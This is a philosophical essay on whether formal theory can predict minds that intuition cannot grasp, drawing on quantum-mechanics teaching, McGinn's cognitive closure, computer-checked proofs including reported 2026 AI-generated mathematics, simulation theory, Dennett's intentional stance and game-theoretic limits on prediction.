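Shtulman and Valcarcel favour psychologist Stellan Ohlsson's model, in which the learner ends up with two competing theories and comes to rely on the more useful one. The model predicts that the old theory loses influence the longer a person has held the new one. Shtulman and Valcarcel's accuracy figures modestly support this. When the theories conflicted, students' accuracy was 19 percentage points lower in subjects such as fractions, which they had relearned as children, and 23 points lower in subjects such as mechanics, which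 people usually relearn later if at all. The response times are less helpful because they report an average delay of 507 milliseconds in the later subjects, but their own figures for the separate subjects average about 300, which is less than the delay in the earlier subjects.

### Is the strangeness in people or in physics?

Yudkowsky's *Quantum Explanations* (2008) takes the most optimistic view of what training can do. He argues that quantum mechanics is not weird. It existed long before people did, and if their intuitions conflict with it, the intuitions are wrong. He wants students to become natives of a quantum universe instead of "reluctant tourists", and thinks teachers prevent this by leading them through the historical confusion about particles and waves. He would start with the mathematics of amplitudes in the simplest cases.

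This advice rests on a claim about surprise. In *Think Like Reality*, Yudkowsky treats an intuition as a model that assigns probabilities to events, and a surprising event as one to which the model gave a low probability. If the photons in the interferometer behaved like balls, the chance that ten in a row would all reach a particular detector would be 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Quantum mechanics gives that result a probability of 1. Whether the result is surprising therefore depends on the model used to predict it.

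This seems right, but it does not show that anyone can replace the model in their head. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can force the change, and that pretending quantum physics feels natural only hides the confusion. The experiments on scientists suggest that the change may also be incomplete.

Another objection is that some of the strangeness may belong to quantum mechanics itself. When MinibearRex (2012) reopened the essay for discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader called Shmi replied that the theory fully deserves its reputation. Shmi thought the many-worlds interpretation, which Yudkowsky uses to teach the theory, makes it seem intuitive only until someone asks a hard question, such as how exactly worlds split when several events happen so far apart that no light could pass between them. Scientific American's *Quantum Physics Isn't as Weird as You Think. It's Weirder* grants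 that thinking of particles as waves removes much of the mystery. But when someone measures a spread-out wave, all of it turns up in one place, and the equations for the wave do not explain why. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret this.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that many scientists dispute his realism, the view that the equations of quantum mechanics describe the world itself, though he thinks most theoretical physicists probably share it. But if the theory leaves measurement unexplained, a student who felt completely comfortable with measurement would have stopped noticing a gap. Trained intuition can make people comfortable with a mistake, as the many-worlds argument in Elitzur and Vaidman's footnote showed. So feeling comfortable with a theory, whether of photons or of minds, is poor evidence that one has understood it.

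### Which minds could train an intuition

A leftover intuition does little harm to someone with a good theory and time to apply it. In Shtulman and Young's experiments, it delayed responses by about an eighth of a second. The intuition matters more when people have to judge quickly, and most when they have no theory to overrule it.

With an unfamiliar mind, that first impression is likely to come from experience of people. Barlev (2015), in *Core intuitions about persons co-exist and interfere with acquired Christian beliefs*, used the timed-statement method to study how Christians think about God, who they believe has powers that no person has, such as being everywhere at once. Shtulman and Young list later work by Barlev and two colleagues among the studies in which people answered more slowly and less accurately when their beliefs and intuitions conflicted. Years of belief had not removed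 the assumption that a mind works like a person's. Someone who knows that a machine is not human might make the same kind of mistake when hurried, though Barlev did not test this.

Building a better intuition requires reliable cues and the chance to learn them, the two conditions Kahneman and Klein found in real expertise. The learner usually needs many attempts and prompt feedback on which were right. The maze volunteers could get this feedback because a computer already had the location of the start. Physics students can get it by checking their guesses against calculated answers. In both cases somebody already had a correct theory, and practice turned it into quick judgement. Without a theory of an unfamiliar mind, the only way to check a guess is to wait and see what the mind does.

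People can often train their intuition about animals. Someone who works with bats or octopuses sees many individuals do similar things every day, and soon finds out whether a guess was right. A game-playing program offers even better practice, since it can play thousands of games under fixed rules, each with a clear result. Grandmasters have learned new ideas from one such program.

A program is harder to learn from when its makers keep changing it, because cues that were reliable in one version may mislead in the next. Practice with weak versions can even do harm if it leaves people confident about a stronger version with options the weak ones lacked. An agent whose plans take decades gives observers too few results to learn from, even if it behaves consistently.

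People get almost no training in predicting a mind they meet only once, such as a visiting extraterrestrial or the first machine far more capable than any before it. Suppose eighty observers each predict three of its important decisions, each with two equally likely outcomes. If they all guess, each has a 1/8 chance of being right all three times, so about ten would have a perfect record. Some of those ten would probably believe that they had developed a feel for how the mind thinks.

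## Whether an answer that cannot be grasped can still be found

People might discover a true theory of how a strange mind behaves even if nobody developed an intuition for it, as physicists did for the atom in 1925. But the philosophers known as the "new mysterians" believe that humans can never discover some true theories. Their main example is a theory of how brains produce consciousness. If they are right about consciousness, there may also be minds whose workings no human could describe.

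### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known definition of this idea in 1989. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) quote it in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. A type of mind M is *cognitively closed* to a property P (or a theory T) if and only if M's procedures for forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of P" (or an understanding of T). A dog, for example, is cognitively closed to the properties of electrons.

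The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes *problems*, which people have not solved but could, from *mysteries*, which they could not solve even in principle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls a mind with such limits "epistemically bounded". The thought behind these views is that human brains evolved to deal with our ancestors' practical problems, so it would be surprising if they happened to be equipped to grasp every truth about the universe.

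Much ordinary ignorance does not count as closure. Vlerick and Boudry point out that the limit has to come from the mind itself. Nobody can see past the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an alien in the same place, however intelligent. If nature is indeterministic, even a godlike mind could do no better than the odds quantum mechanics gives. The limit must also hold in principle, so a lack of time or money is not enough. And it must be complete, meaning that people cannot produce a true theory at all.

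### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn does not think that consciousness is supernatural. He believes that a scientific explanation exists and that human minds cannot reach it. His 1989 paper, *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains why the brain produces consciousness.
2. People could discover P only by introspection, by observing brains, or by inferring it from what they observe.
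3. Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. The senses show things laid out in space, and nothing they could show inside a brain would be the link to experience.
5. Inference does not help, because people form new theoretical concepts by extending the ones they already apply to the data. Physical data about the brain lead only to more physical concepts.
6. People therefore cannot form the concept of P, and are cognitively closed to the explanation.

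The claim about inference is the easiest to doubt. Physicists have introduced concepts very unlike anything they observe, such as the complex amplitudes they use to predict detector clicks. McGinn could reply that a click is still a physical event, and that neuroscientists never have to mention experience to explain a measurement of a brain. But neuroscientists can ask people what they feel and treat the answers as data, so it isn't obvious that their theories must stay within physical concepts.

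In a 1993 book, McGinn extended his view to free will, the self, meaning and knowledge. He also proposed a general explanation of why people fail to understand such topics, the CALM conjecture, short for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". He suggested that people understand a thing by breaking it into simple elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine. For example, they can explain the pressure of a gas by adding up the impacts of its molecules. McGinn thinks that conscious states are not products of brain components in this sense, so a mind that can only think combinatorially will never explain them.

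Quantum mechanics also seems to count somewhat against this conjecture. Physicists describe entangled pairs exactly, although nobody can derive a pair's joint state from separate descriptions of its parts. Perhaps McGinn could define "combinatorial" broadly enough to include their mathematics, but then it is less clear why the definition would exclude a theory of consciousness.

### Two senses of "understanding"

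Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understand". In the *representational* sense, a person understands part of the world if they have accurate and coherent representations of it. In the *psychological* sense, a person understands a theory if it makes sense to them, whether or not it is true. A historian can understand Ptolemy's astronomy perfectly in the psychological sense. But someone who believes Ptolemy that the sun circles the earth does not understand the sun's movement across the sky in the representational sense.

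Because either kind of understanding can occur without the other, Vlerick and Boudry distinguish four predicaments that people might be in:

| Can people reach the true theory? | Does a theory make sense to them? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | Microscopic organisms can kill people |
| No | No, the true one would baffle them | Consciousness, if McGinn is right and someone handed us the answer |
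| No | Yes, but a false one | A philosopher satisfied with a wrong theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |

Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who says that the germ theory of disease was once about as hard to believe as quantum mechanics is now. They illustrate the third predicament with Aristotle's physics and Ptolemy's astronomy, but neither strictly fits, because people later found better theories and so were never closed to them. McGinn's own examples fit better. He thinks that philosophers who reduce consciousness to brain states, or deny that it exists, feel that they have solved the problem when they have only lost sight of it.

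Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of overlooking the last predicament, in which people have a true theory that makes no sense to them. McGinn writes that the head "spins" when people think about consciousness, and that its link to the brain seems "eerie". These reactions may show that the true theory would never feel right, but they do not show that nobody could find it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that a feeling of understanding is the wrong test, because people have felt that they understood many false theories and might possess a true one without ever having the feeling.

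Vlerick and Boudry's main example is superposition, which they describe as a particle being in two places at the same time. The photon in the interferometer, which has an amplitude for each arm, is in such a state. Few people can make intuitive sense of this, but anyone who follows the rules can predict which detector will click. Vlerick and Boudry compare the physicist to a mathematician who handles infinity with equations but struggles to grasp what infinite space would be like.

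In a 1964 lecture, Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." Vlerick and Boudry cite a sharper version attributed to him, that anyone who thinks they understand quantum mechanics does not understand it. They take the first "understand" in the psychological sense and the second in the representational sense. On this reading, anyone who feels comfortable with quantum mechanics must have replaced it with a simpler, false theory.

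That goes too far, because physicists who can predict a result without calculating have a real if partial grasp, which they get from the correct theory. Elsewhere, Vlerick and Boudry are more careful. They call superposition only a good candidate for something people can never grasp, and add that people can stretch their intuitions. Their argument holds even if people eventually grasp superposition. The early success of matrix mechanics showed that people can at least reach a true theory before it makes sense to them.

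### What the reply leaves open

Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument does not show that the human mind is closed to some aspects of the world. In a footnote, they say that it may well be closed to some, perhaps including the ones on McGinn's list.

Even this more modest claim may be too strong. Their reply works well against the passages in which McGinn describes bewilderment, but they mention the CALM conjecture only in another footnote and never answer it separately. Both the conjecture and the 1989 premise about inference concern which concepts people can form, not how a theory feels. If either were true, closure would follow even for someone who never felt bewildered. The better objection to both is that McGinn has given little evidence for them and that there are some apparent counterexamples in physics.

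The success of science cannot settle whether humans can find every true theory. Vlerick and Boudry rightly say that Newton, Darwin and the founders of quantum mechanics all overturned common sense. But the history of science contains only theories that people managed to find, and it would look the same if there were others that no human could find. It is therefore strong evidence that people can find counterintuitive theories. Some who think human thought is general enough for any explanation believe that people can find all true theories, but the history of science is much weaker evidence for that.

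### Tools that extend the mind

People rarely think with their brains alone. They use paper, instruments, computers and each other, so a group with the right equipment might be able to represent what an unaided brain cannot. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science?*, argue that people can combine these "mind-extension devices" without limit. They therefore shift the burden of proof to anyone who declares something a mystery, who should have to show that no possible combination of devices would bring people any closer to solving it.

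Nobody could meet this demand by checking every combination. Thirty devices can be combined in 2³⁰ − 1 ways, more than a billion, not counting different orders of use or devices not yet invented. But mathematicians sometimes rule out every combination at once. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no sequence of steps with a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. These tools can produce only lengths that can be reached from 1 using ordinary arithmetic and square roots. Dividing a 60-degree angle this way would require a length *x* for which 8*x*³ − 6*x* − 1 = 0, and none of those lengths satisfies the equation.

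A pessimist about consciousness could in principle hope for a proof like Wantzel's. However, Wantzel's proof applies only to the tools it specifies, and anyone can trisect an angle using a straightedge with two marks on it. A proof that something is a mystery would have to cover tools that nobody has thought of yet, and it is hard to see what such a proof would start from. Still, the lack of a proof does not refute the pessimist, so the question remains open. Boudry and colleagues have shown only that the pessimist has the harder case to make.

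The meaning of "solving" is also unclear here. Suppose a machine printed out a correct theory of consciousness that no person could understand. By McGinn's definition, people would still be closed to the theory, because their concepts would not extend to it. Vlerick and Boudry define closure as being unable to produce the true theory, so by their definition people would not be closed to it, since they would have produced it by building the machine. But Vlerick and Boudry also say that representational understanding requires a coherent network of representations, which people would not get from a printout they couldn't understand.

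### Proofs that people check but cannot follow

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. They showed that if some maps needed five colours, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, the computer established that one could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours and extend the colouring to the original. Therefore, no map can need five colours.

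No person had checked all the cases, because there were too many to survey. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians had let something like experiment into their subject. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed much of the remaining doubt by rewriting the whole proof in a formal language, so that another program could check every step. But people could always follow the plan of the proof and see why the cases were enough to prove the theorem.

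In some recent proofs, even the plan is hard to find. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on it for 88 hours and produced a dense 166-page manuscript, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians largely accepted the result because the code compiled. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, and James Maynard of Oxford said that people had found it very hard to get any understanding from it.

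It turned out that the computer had not checked the proof in the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the manuscript with the Lean code and found that they differ. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) goes through such differences line by line. In one step, the manuscript takes the fourth power of a function out of an expression, while the Lean code takes out the second power and does not use an earlier result that the manuscript cites. Hansen still thinks that the code solves the problem. But a reader who got stuck on a step in the manuscript could not assume that the computer had checked it.

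A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI announced a far larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in 372 groups of related results. By late November about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a wrong sign, which invalidated one argument and the two papers that relied on it, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats the company's statement that an internal audit found the wrong sign, while Infobae's later report credits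 outside experts.

Mathematicians have since given mixed verdicts, and nobody has judged the collection as a whole. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the unchecked ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

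The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function important in the study of prime numbers all have real part exactly 1/2. The model produced a claimed proof that none has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript contains an argument for the weaker bound of 11/12. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. By late October, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech believed the weaker result was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*. People had edited that manuscript for readability, which presumably made it easier to review.

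### What the checker knows

A person could run the Lean code for the Navier-Stokes proof and see it compile without being able to follow the argument. They would then know that the statement in the code follows from the axioms of mathematics, provided that the checking program works and the statement means what they think it means. They could examine the statement themselves, since it is usually far shorter than its proof, and check any single step by hand. This puts them in a much better position than someone who accepts a machine's answer without checking it.

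Most mathematicians are closer to that second position with another of OpenAI's claims. In late October the company said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, the framework underlying much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can neither follow the proof nor check it.

The person with the Lean code still does not know why the theorem is true. They cannot say which idea makes the proof work or whether the method would solve a similar problem. They could delete an assumption and run the code again, but a failure would show only that this proof needs the assumption. Someone who understood the argument could often tell whether a different proof could do without it.

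For many purposes, not understanding a proof does no harm. A printer who has heard of the four-colour theorem can plan an atlas without budgeting for a fifth colour of ink, and reading the proof would not make the plan any safer. People can also use the theorem as a premise in further reasoning even if none of them could defend it. In the same way, people could rely on a checked derivation about how a mind will behave without understanding the derivation, so long as its assumptions about the mind were true.

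However, these cases are easier than the one McGinn has in mind. Mathematicians understand the Navier-Stokes result, and only the route to it is obscure. If a theory used concepts that people could not form, a program might certify its theorems, but nobody would understand them. People could still test such a theory if some of its consequences concerned things they can observe. A theory of an alien mind might be completely incomprehensible and yet imply that the mind will move north tomorrow, which anyone could check.

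## Whether the method of physics carries over to minds

Even a baffling theory of an alien mind would be useful if its predictions came true, but somebody has to find the theory first. Physicists found the rules for photons without being able to picture one, which suggests that people could find the rules for a strange mind in the same way. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. People have used formal reasoning to predict physical phenomena that they could not intuit.
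2. Minds are lawful systems too, because brains and computers obey the same laws of nature as everything else.
3. If formal reasoning can predict one lawful system that defeats intuition, it can predict others.
4. Therefore, formal reasoning can predict minds that people cannot intuit.

The interferometer establishes the first premise, and anyone who thinks minds are physical will accept the second. People usually leave the third unstated, and it is false as it stands. The weather obeys well-known laws, but nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next year, because small errors in measuring today's air grow until they make the forecast useless. The argument therefore works only if minds resemble photons in the respects that made photons predictable, such as following compact laws and allowing repeatable experiments.

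### Simulation and theory

People predict minds every day, and philosophers have two main accounts of how. On the simulation account, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed independently in 1986, people put themselves in each other's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player guessing her opponent's next move. She imagines having her opponent's goals and beliefs, decides what move she would make, without making it, and attributes that decision to her opponent.

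On the rival account, which philosophers call theory-theory, people apply generalisations about minds, usually without being aware of them. One is that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will achieve it, they will decide to do it, other things being equal. For example, if Steve wants a banana and believes the shop has some, he will probably go to the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes a disagreement about where such generalisations come from. Some psychologists think children work them out from evidence, as scientists do. Others think people inherit many of them in a specialised part of the mind that their other knowledge cannot revise.

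Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare predicting people by theory or by simulation to predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model and test it. Someone who simulates another person doesn't have to build a model, because they use their own mind as one.

Simulating a person is easier than predicting their behaviour from a theory. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation gives the kind of rule a theorist might need to predict what someone will do after losing a credit card. The rule has several nested conditions about what the person believes will happen and what they want to avoid. Someone using simulation instead asks "What would I do?" and uses the reasoning ability they already have. But the entry recommends this only for predicting "beings that reason the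 way we do".

The leading simulation theorists disagree about whether the predictor needs introspection. Alvin Goldman, who defended the account in *Interpretation psychologized* (1989), thinks the predictor identifies the simulated state by introspection and then attributes it to the other person. Gordon thinks the predictor imagines *being* the other person, as an actor becomes a character, and needs no introspection. On both versions the predictor uses their own mind as a model of the other person's, so the prediction is only as good as the resemblance between the two. Metapsychology's *Simulating Minds*, a review of Goldman's later book, compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge in a wind tunnel, where the engineer has to assume that the model and the bridge will behave similarly.

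### Why theory can go further

A bat in a completely dark barn flies quickly between the beams. Someone who predicts its behaviour by imagining themselves in the barn will expect it to move slowly and bump into things. They can correct the simulation by imagining that they know where the beams are, but they only know to do this because zoologists discovered that bats use sonar. Simulation theorists say that people adjust for the differences they notice and otherwise attribute their own states to others. With an unfamiliar mind, people don't know which differences matter, so they will fail to adjust for many of them.

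A person can use a theory of sonar to predict limits on what a bat can do without knowing what sonar feels like. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second. If a moth 1.7 metres away changes direction, the echo that reveals the turn takes 1.7/340 seconds, or 5 milliseconds, to reach the bat, so a bat relying on sonar cannot react any sooner. It also cannot use sonar to tell a red card from a green one with the same shape and texture.

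People can use simulation to predict an unfamiliar mind if they use something other than their own mind as the model. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it to see what it will do, even if they think nothing like it. Without a copy, they would have to build a model and know how to make it resemble the original. Aeronautical engineers, for example, know from theory that a one-tenth scale model of an aircraft needs air moving about ten times as fast, or much denser air, to reproduce the same flow.

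The theory people use every day may not work on a strange mind, because they developed or inherited it to predict other people, and it contains nothing about echoes. Theory has the advantage only because people can write a new one.

### Predicting from rationality alone

The intentional stance lets someone predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it acts rationally, without knowing its physical makeup or design. Dennett thought that this could work even for creatures on a distant planet, however unlike humans they were.

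Dennett argued that if natural selection had shaped the creatures, they would mostly respond to common events in ways that helped them survive and reproduce. An observer could work out what was dangerous or useful to creatures with their constitution, and infer what they probably wanted and what information they needed. The observer could then predict that they would do whatever was appropriate, and revise the list of goals when a prediction failed. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it takes only the ideas of rationality, perception and action from human life. He also bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five, and that the same would hold for any Martians people could talk to.

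However, the creatures may not be rational. *Rationality and Charity* (1983) criticises Dennett and others for presuming too much rationality, and argues that psychologists and economists can have good reasons to interpret people's behaviour as irrational. For example, someone who assumed that students were rational would not predict their usual mistake on the bat-and-ball puzzle, which comes from failing to check the first answer that occurs to them.

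Dennett accepted that every actual system is imperfectly rational. He wrote that intentional predictions become more cumbersome as an observer discovers more of a system's imperfections, until the observer has to drop the assumption of rationality and predict from the design stance. One of his own examples suggests that this happens quite early. A man who has learned to press a button under the longer of two displays is shown the Müller-Lyer illusion. Dennett says that he will press the button under the line that *seems* longer, and counts this as an intentional prediction because it concerns what the man believes. But an observer has to know something about human vision to predict which line will seem longer to him. An observer of alien creatures would not know which illusions they suffered from.

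Natural selection guarantees only limited rationality. It favours responses that worked where a creature's ancestors lived, and these can fail elsewhere, as when a moth circles a lamp until it dies. A mind that somebody built doesn't have even that limited guarantee, unless its makers designed it to pursue its goals well, as chess programmers do. The intentional stance, which predicts behaviour by assuming rationality, is therefore a reasonable way to start predicting an unfamiliar mind, but observers will have to learn about the mind's design wherever its behaviour isn't rational.

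### Compact laws and contingent detail

Learning the design of a mind is a different kind of task from learning the laws of photons. A few rules cover every photon in an interferometer, but a mind's behaviour also depends on what it has learned and what has happened to it. No law of nature implies, for example, that a particular woman is afraid of geese. If only 100 independent yes-or-no facts about her past affected what she did, those facts could combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

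Physicists cannot track every molecule in a gas, but statistical mechanics, founded in the nineteenth century, lets them predict the gas's behaviour without doing so. Suppose a box contains *N* molecules, each equally likely to be in the left half or the right. On average half of them will be on the left, and the typical departure from half is 1/(2√*N*). With 100 molecules this is 0.05, so a split of 45 to 55 would be unremarkable. With 10²² molecules, roughly the number in a large glass of air, it is 0.000000000005, so physicists can predict an almost exactly even split without knowing where each molecule is.

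This method works because each molecule makes a tiny, nearly independent contribution, so the contributions average out. By contrast, a combination lock opens only if every digit is right, and knowing the average digit doesn't help. Minds can resemble either. An insurer can forecast quite accurately how many of a million drivers will crash next year, because the differences between drivers mostly average out. But whether one driver turns left at the next junction may depend on a single sentence she heard at breakfast.

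Dennett gave another reason why much of the detail might not matter. In his essay "True Believers", he borrowed the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of Martians so intelligent that people are to them as thermostats are to engineers. As Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* explains, these Martians predict people from the physical stance alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs or desires. Dennett imagined one of them competing against an Earthling to predict what will happen next. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss and will buy wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same answer by tracing a vast number of particles, and cannot see how the Earthling did it with so little information.

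According to the passage in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, the Earthling succeeds because human affairs contain patterns that absorb physical variations "that might as well be considered random". The variations in a gas cancel because there are so many molecules, but those on the husband's journey cancel because he corrects for them, by taking another road if one is closed or trying another shop if the first has no wine. Anyone who knows his purpose can therefore ignore most of what happens on the way.

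This is a good reply to the problem of detail, but only for some predictions, such as where the husband will end up, and not for others, such as which road he will take. The Earthling also had to learn the husband's purpose, a contingent fact, by understanding a telephone call in English. An observer of a strange mind might have no similar way to learn its purpose.

Some philosophers have also doubted that minds have exact laws of their own. The American philosopher Donald Davidson held that every mental event with physical causes or effects has a physical description, but that no general theory could connect the mental with the physical. Nagel reports this view with some sympathy but says he doesn't understand Davidson's argument against such laws. If Davidson is right, the second premise is true of brains but gives no reason to expect exact laws about beliefs and desires. The Earthling,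 though, needs only a rough generalisation such as "people usually go where they have just said they are going".

### Minds that react to being predicted

A photon behaves the same way whether or not a physicist has published a prediction about it, but people often change their behaviour when they learn what others expect. A simple example is the game of matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match, and B wins a dollar from A if they don't.

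If A plays heads with probability *p*, B's average winnings are (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p* from playing heads and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from playing tails. These are equal only when *p* = 1/2. Otherwise, B can exploit A by always choosing the better one. The same reasoning applies to B, so two perfectly rational players will each play heads half the time. Theory gives these frequencies exactly but cannot predict either player's next move. If it could, the player's opponent would use the prediction to win, and the player would then have a reason to choose differently.

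Suppose B now has to pay A two dollars when both coins show heads, and the other stakes stay the same. A should then play heads only 40 percent of the time, although intuition suggests playing heads more often than before. If A plays heads with probability *p*, B wins on average 1 − 3*p* by playing heads and 2*p* − 1 by playing tails, and these are equal when *p* = 2/5. If A favoured heads, B would keep playing tails. Formal reasoning here corrects an intuition about minds, much as it corrects intuitions about photons, although real players may not be rational enough to play this way.

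These calculations assume that each player knows what the other wants. Foster and Young (2001) drop that assumption in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. In their version, the loser buys the winner a treat that depends on the coins. A gets an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the coins differ, B gets a coke or a bag of chips. The players meet once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes any of these treats.

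Suppose B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails is due. A predicts tails and so plays tails. But if B is good at predicting A, B will expect this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever both players settle on a definite move, at least one has misjudged the other. They can both be right only if at least one intends to choose at random, and a strictly rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same.

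Foster and Young work out what this would take. Say that B, after those ten days, expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. Writing *u* for how much B likes or dislikes each result, B is indifferent only if

0.127 *u*(buying a cone) + 0.873 *u*(eating chips) = 0.127 *u*(drinking a coke) + 0.873 *u*(buying a shake).

B's tastes could be any numbers within some range, but ten days of play can lead B to only a finite number of predictions. The chance that B's tastes satisfy the equation exactly is therefore zero, on that day or any other.

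The argument so far assumes that the players think only about the current day, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. In some games of this kind, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use. Learning to predict here requires only that the average squared gap between a player's forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, so a player could meet this standard despite occasional bad forecasts.

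The proof requires players who always take the better option, however small its advantage, so the result may not apply to people who choose somewhat at random between nearly equal options. The result also concerns only prediction by the players. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regularities in the players' average behaviour, which can settle at the frequencies that game theory predicts. An observer who neither plays nor reveals a forecast is closer to a physicist's position than a player is.

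A forecast can still come true when people react to it, provided the forecaster takes their reaction into account. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a fraction *f* of a town will attend a festival and, because some residents avoid crowds, the fraction who actually attend is 0.9 − 0.5*f*. A forecast of 60 percent will come true, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Drivers at a junction even try to be predictable, because each is safer if the other knows what they will do. Prediction is hard in matching pennies because the players' interests are opposed, so each has a reason to defeat the other's predictions.

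### Minds that change between trials

The physicists in Delft could combine their trials because they prepared each pair of electrons in the same way. Returning a mind to an earlier state is much harder. The penny players produce one of four results each day, so after ten days there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. On the eleventh day each player remembers one of these histories, and that exact situation will never occur again.

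A theory can still succeed if it describes how the player changes. Under a learning rule that game theorists call fictitious play, a player treats the fraction of past rounds in which the opponent played heads as the probability of heads next time, and chooses the best reply. In Foster and Young's example, A has played heads on six of the ten days. If B followed this rule in the version with dollar stakes, B would expect heads with probability 0.6 and play tails. B's behaviour would change with the count, but anyone who knew the rule and the history could predict every move except when the count was tied.

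The theorist therefore needs to hold constant the rule that leads from a mind's history to its behaviour. Computer programs are convenient because their makers can save a copy and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Zoologists cannot return a bat to an earlier state, but they can compare many bats of the same species and age. A single mind that nobody can copy is much harder to study, especially if it changes the way it learns. Its observers would then also need a theory of that change, and might get only one chance to test it.

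### What Nagel's bat would still keep to itself

Even if zoologists overcame all these difficulties for bats and could predict every turn in a bat's flight, they would still not know what sonar is like for the bat. Nagel thought that this gap follows from the method that makes physics successful, which is to describe things in ways that depend less and less on how they appear to human senses. For example, physicists treat sound as a wave in air. A deaf person can understand this theory as well as anyone else, but it leaves out what hearing is like. That omission matters only if the aim is to understand the experience of hearing rather than sound itself.

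Nagel thought that people can know something about a bat's experience. They can describe its sonar as a kind of three-dimensional forward perception and suppose that bats feel some version of pain, fear and hunger. He suggested that blind people who detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane might be able to imagine a little more. He also hoped that philosophers would develop an "objective phenomenology", which would describe the structure of experiences in terms that creatures without those experiences could understand. It might explain part of what seeing is like to someone blind from birth, and do so better than the remark that red is like the sound of a trumpet, though he expected it to leave something out.

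A theory that leaves out experience could predict behaviour correctly even if conscious states cause behaviour, which Nagel doesn't deny. If the pain that makes a bat flinch is also an event in the bat's brain, the theory already includes it under another description. Nagel thought there was some reason to believe this without understanding how it could be true. He compared it to locking a caterpillar in a safe and finding a butterfly there weeks later. Someone who had never heard of metamorphosis could reasonably conclude that one had become the other, but would have no idea how. If experience affected behaviour in some way that no physical description captured, the zoologists' predictions should go wrong, and they could discover the gap by looking for the errors.

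### The form of the argument that survives

The original argument fails because being lawful is not enough to make something predictable. A more limited version avoids the problem:

1. Formal reasoning can predict a feature of a system that people cannot intuit if the feature depends on facts they can learn, if they can allow for any effect of the prediction itself, and if the rule behind the feature stays constant for long enough to test.
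2. Some features of minds that people cannot intuit meet these conditions.
3. Therefore, formal reasoning can predict some features of such minds.

Both premises are well supported. The bat's reaction time meets the conditions, although nobody can imagine sonar. The frequency of heads among rational players also meets them, although it contradicts most people's first guess. But the second premise covers only some features of minds, and observers can't learn from physics which features of a new mind will qualify. They have to study the mind itself. They will probably have more success working out the limits on what it can sense, where its purposes lead it and how it behaves on average than predicting its next move, particularly if it has a reason to hide that move.

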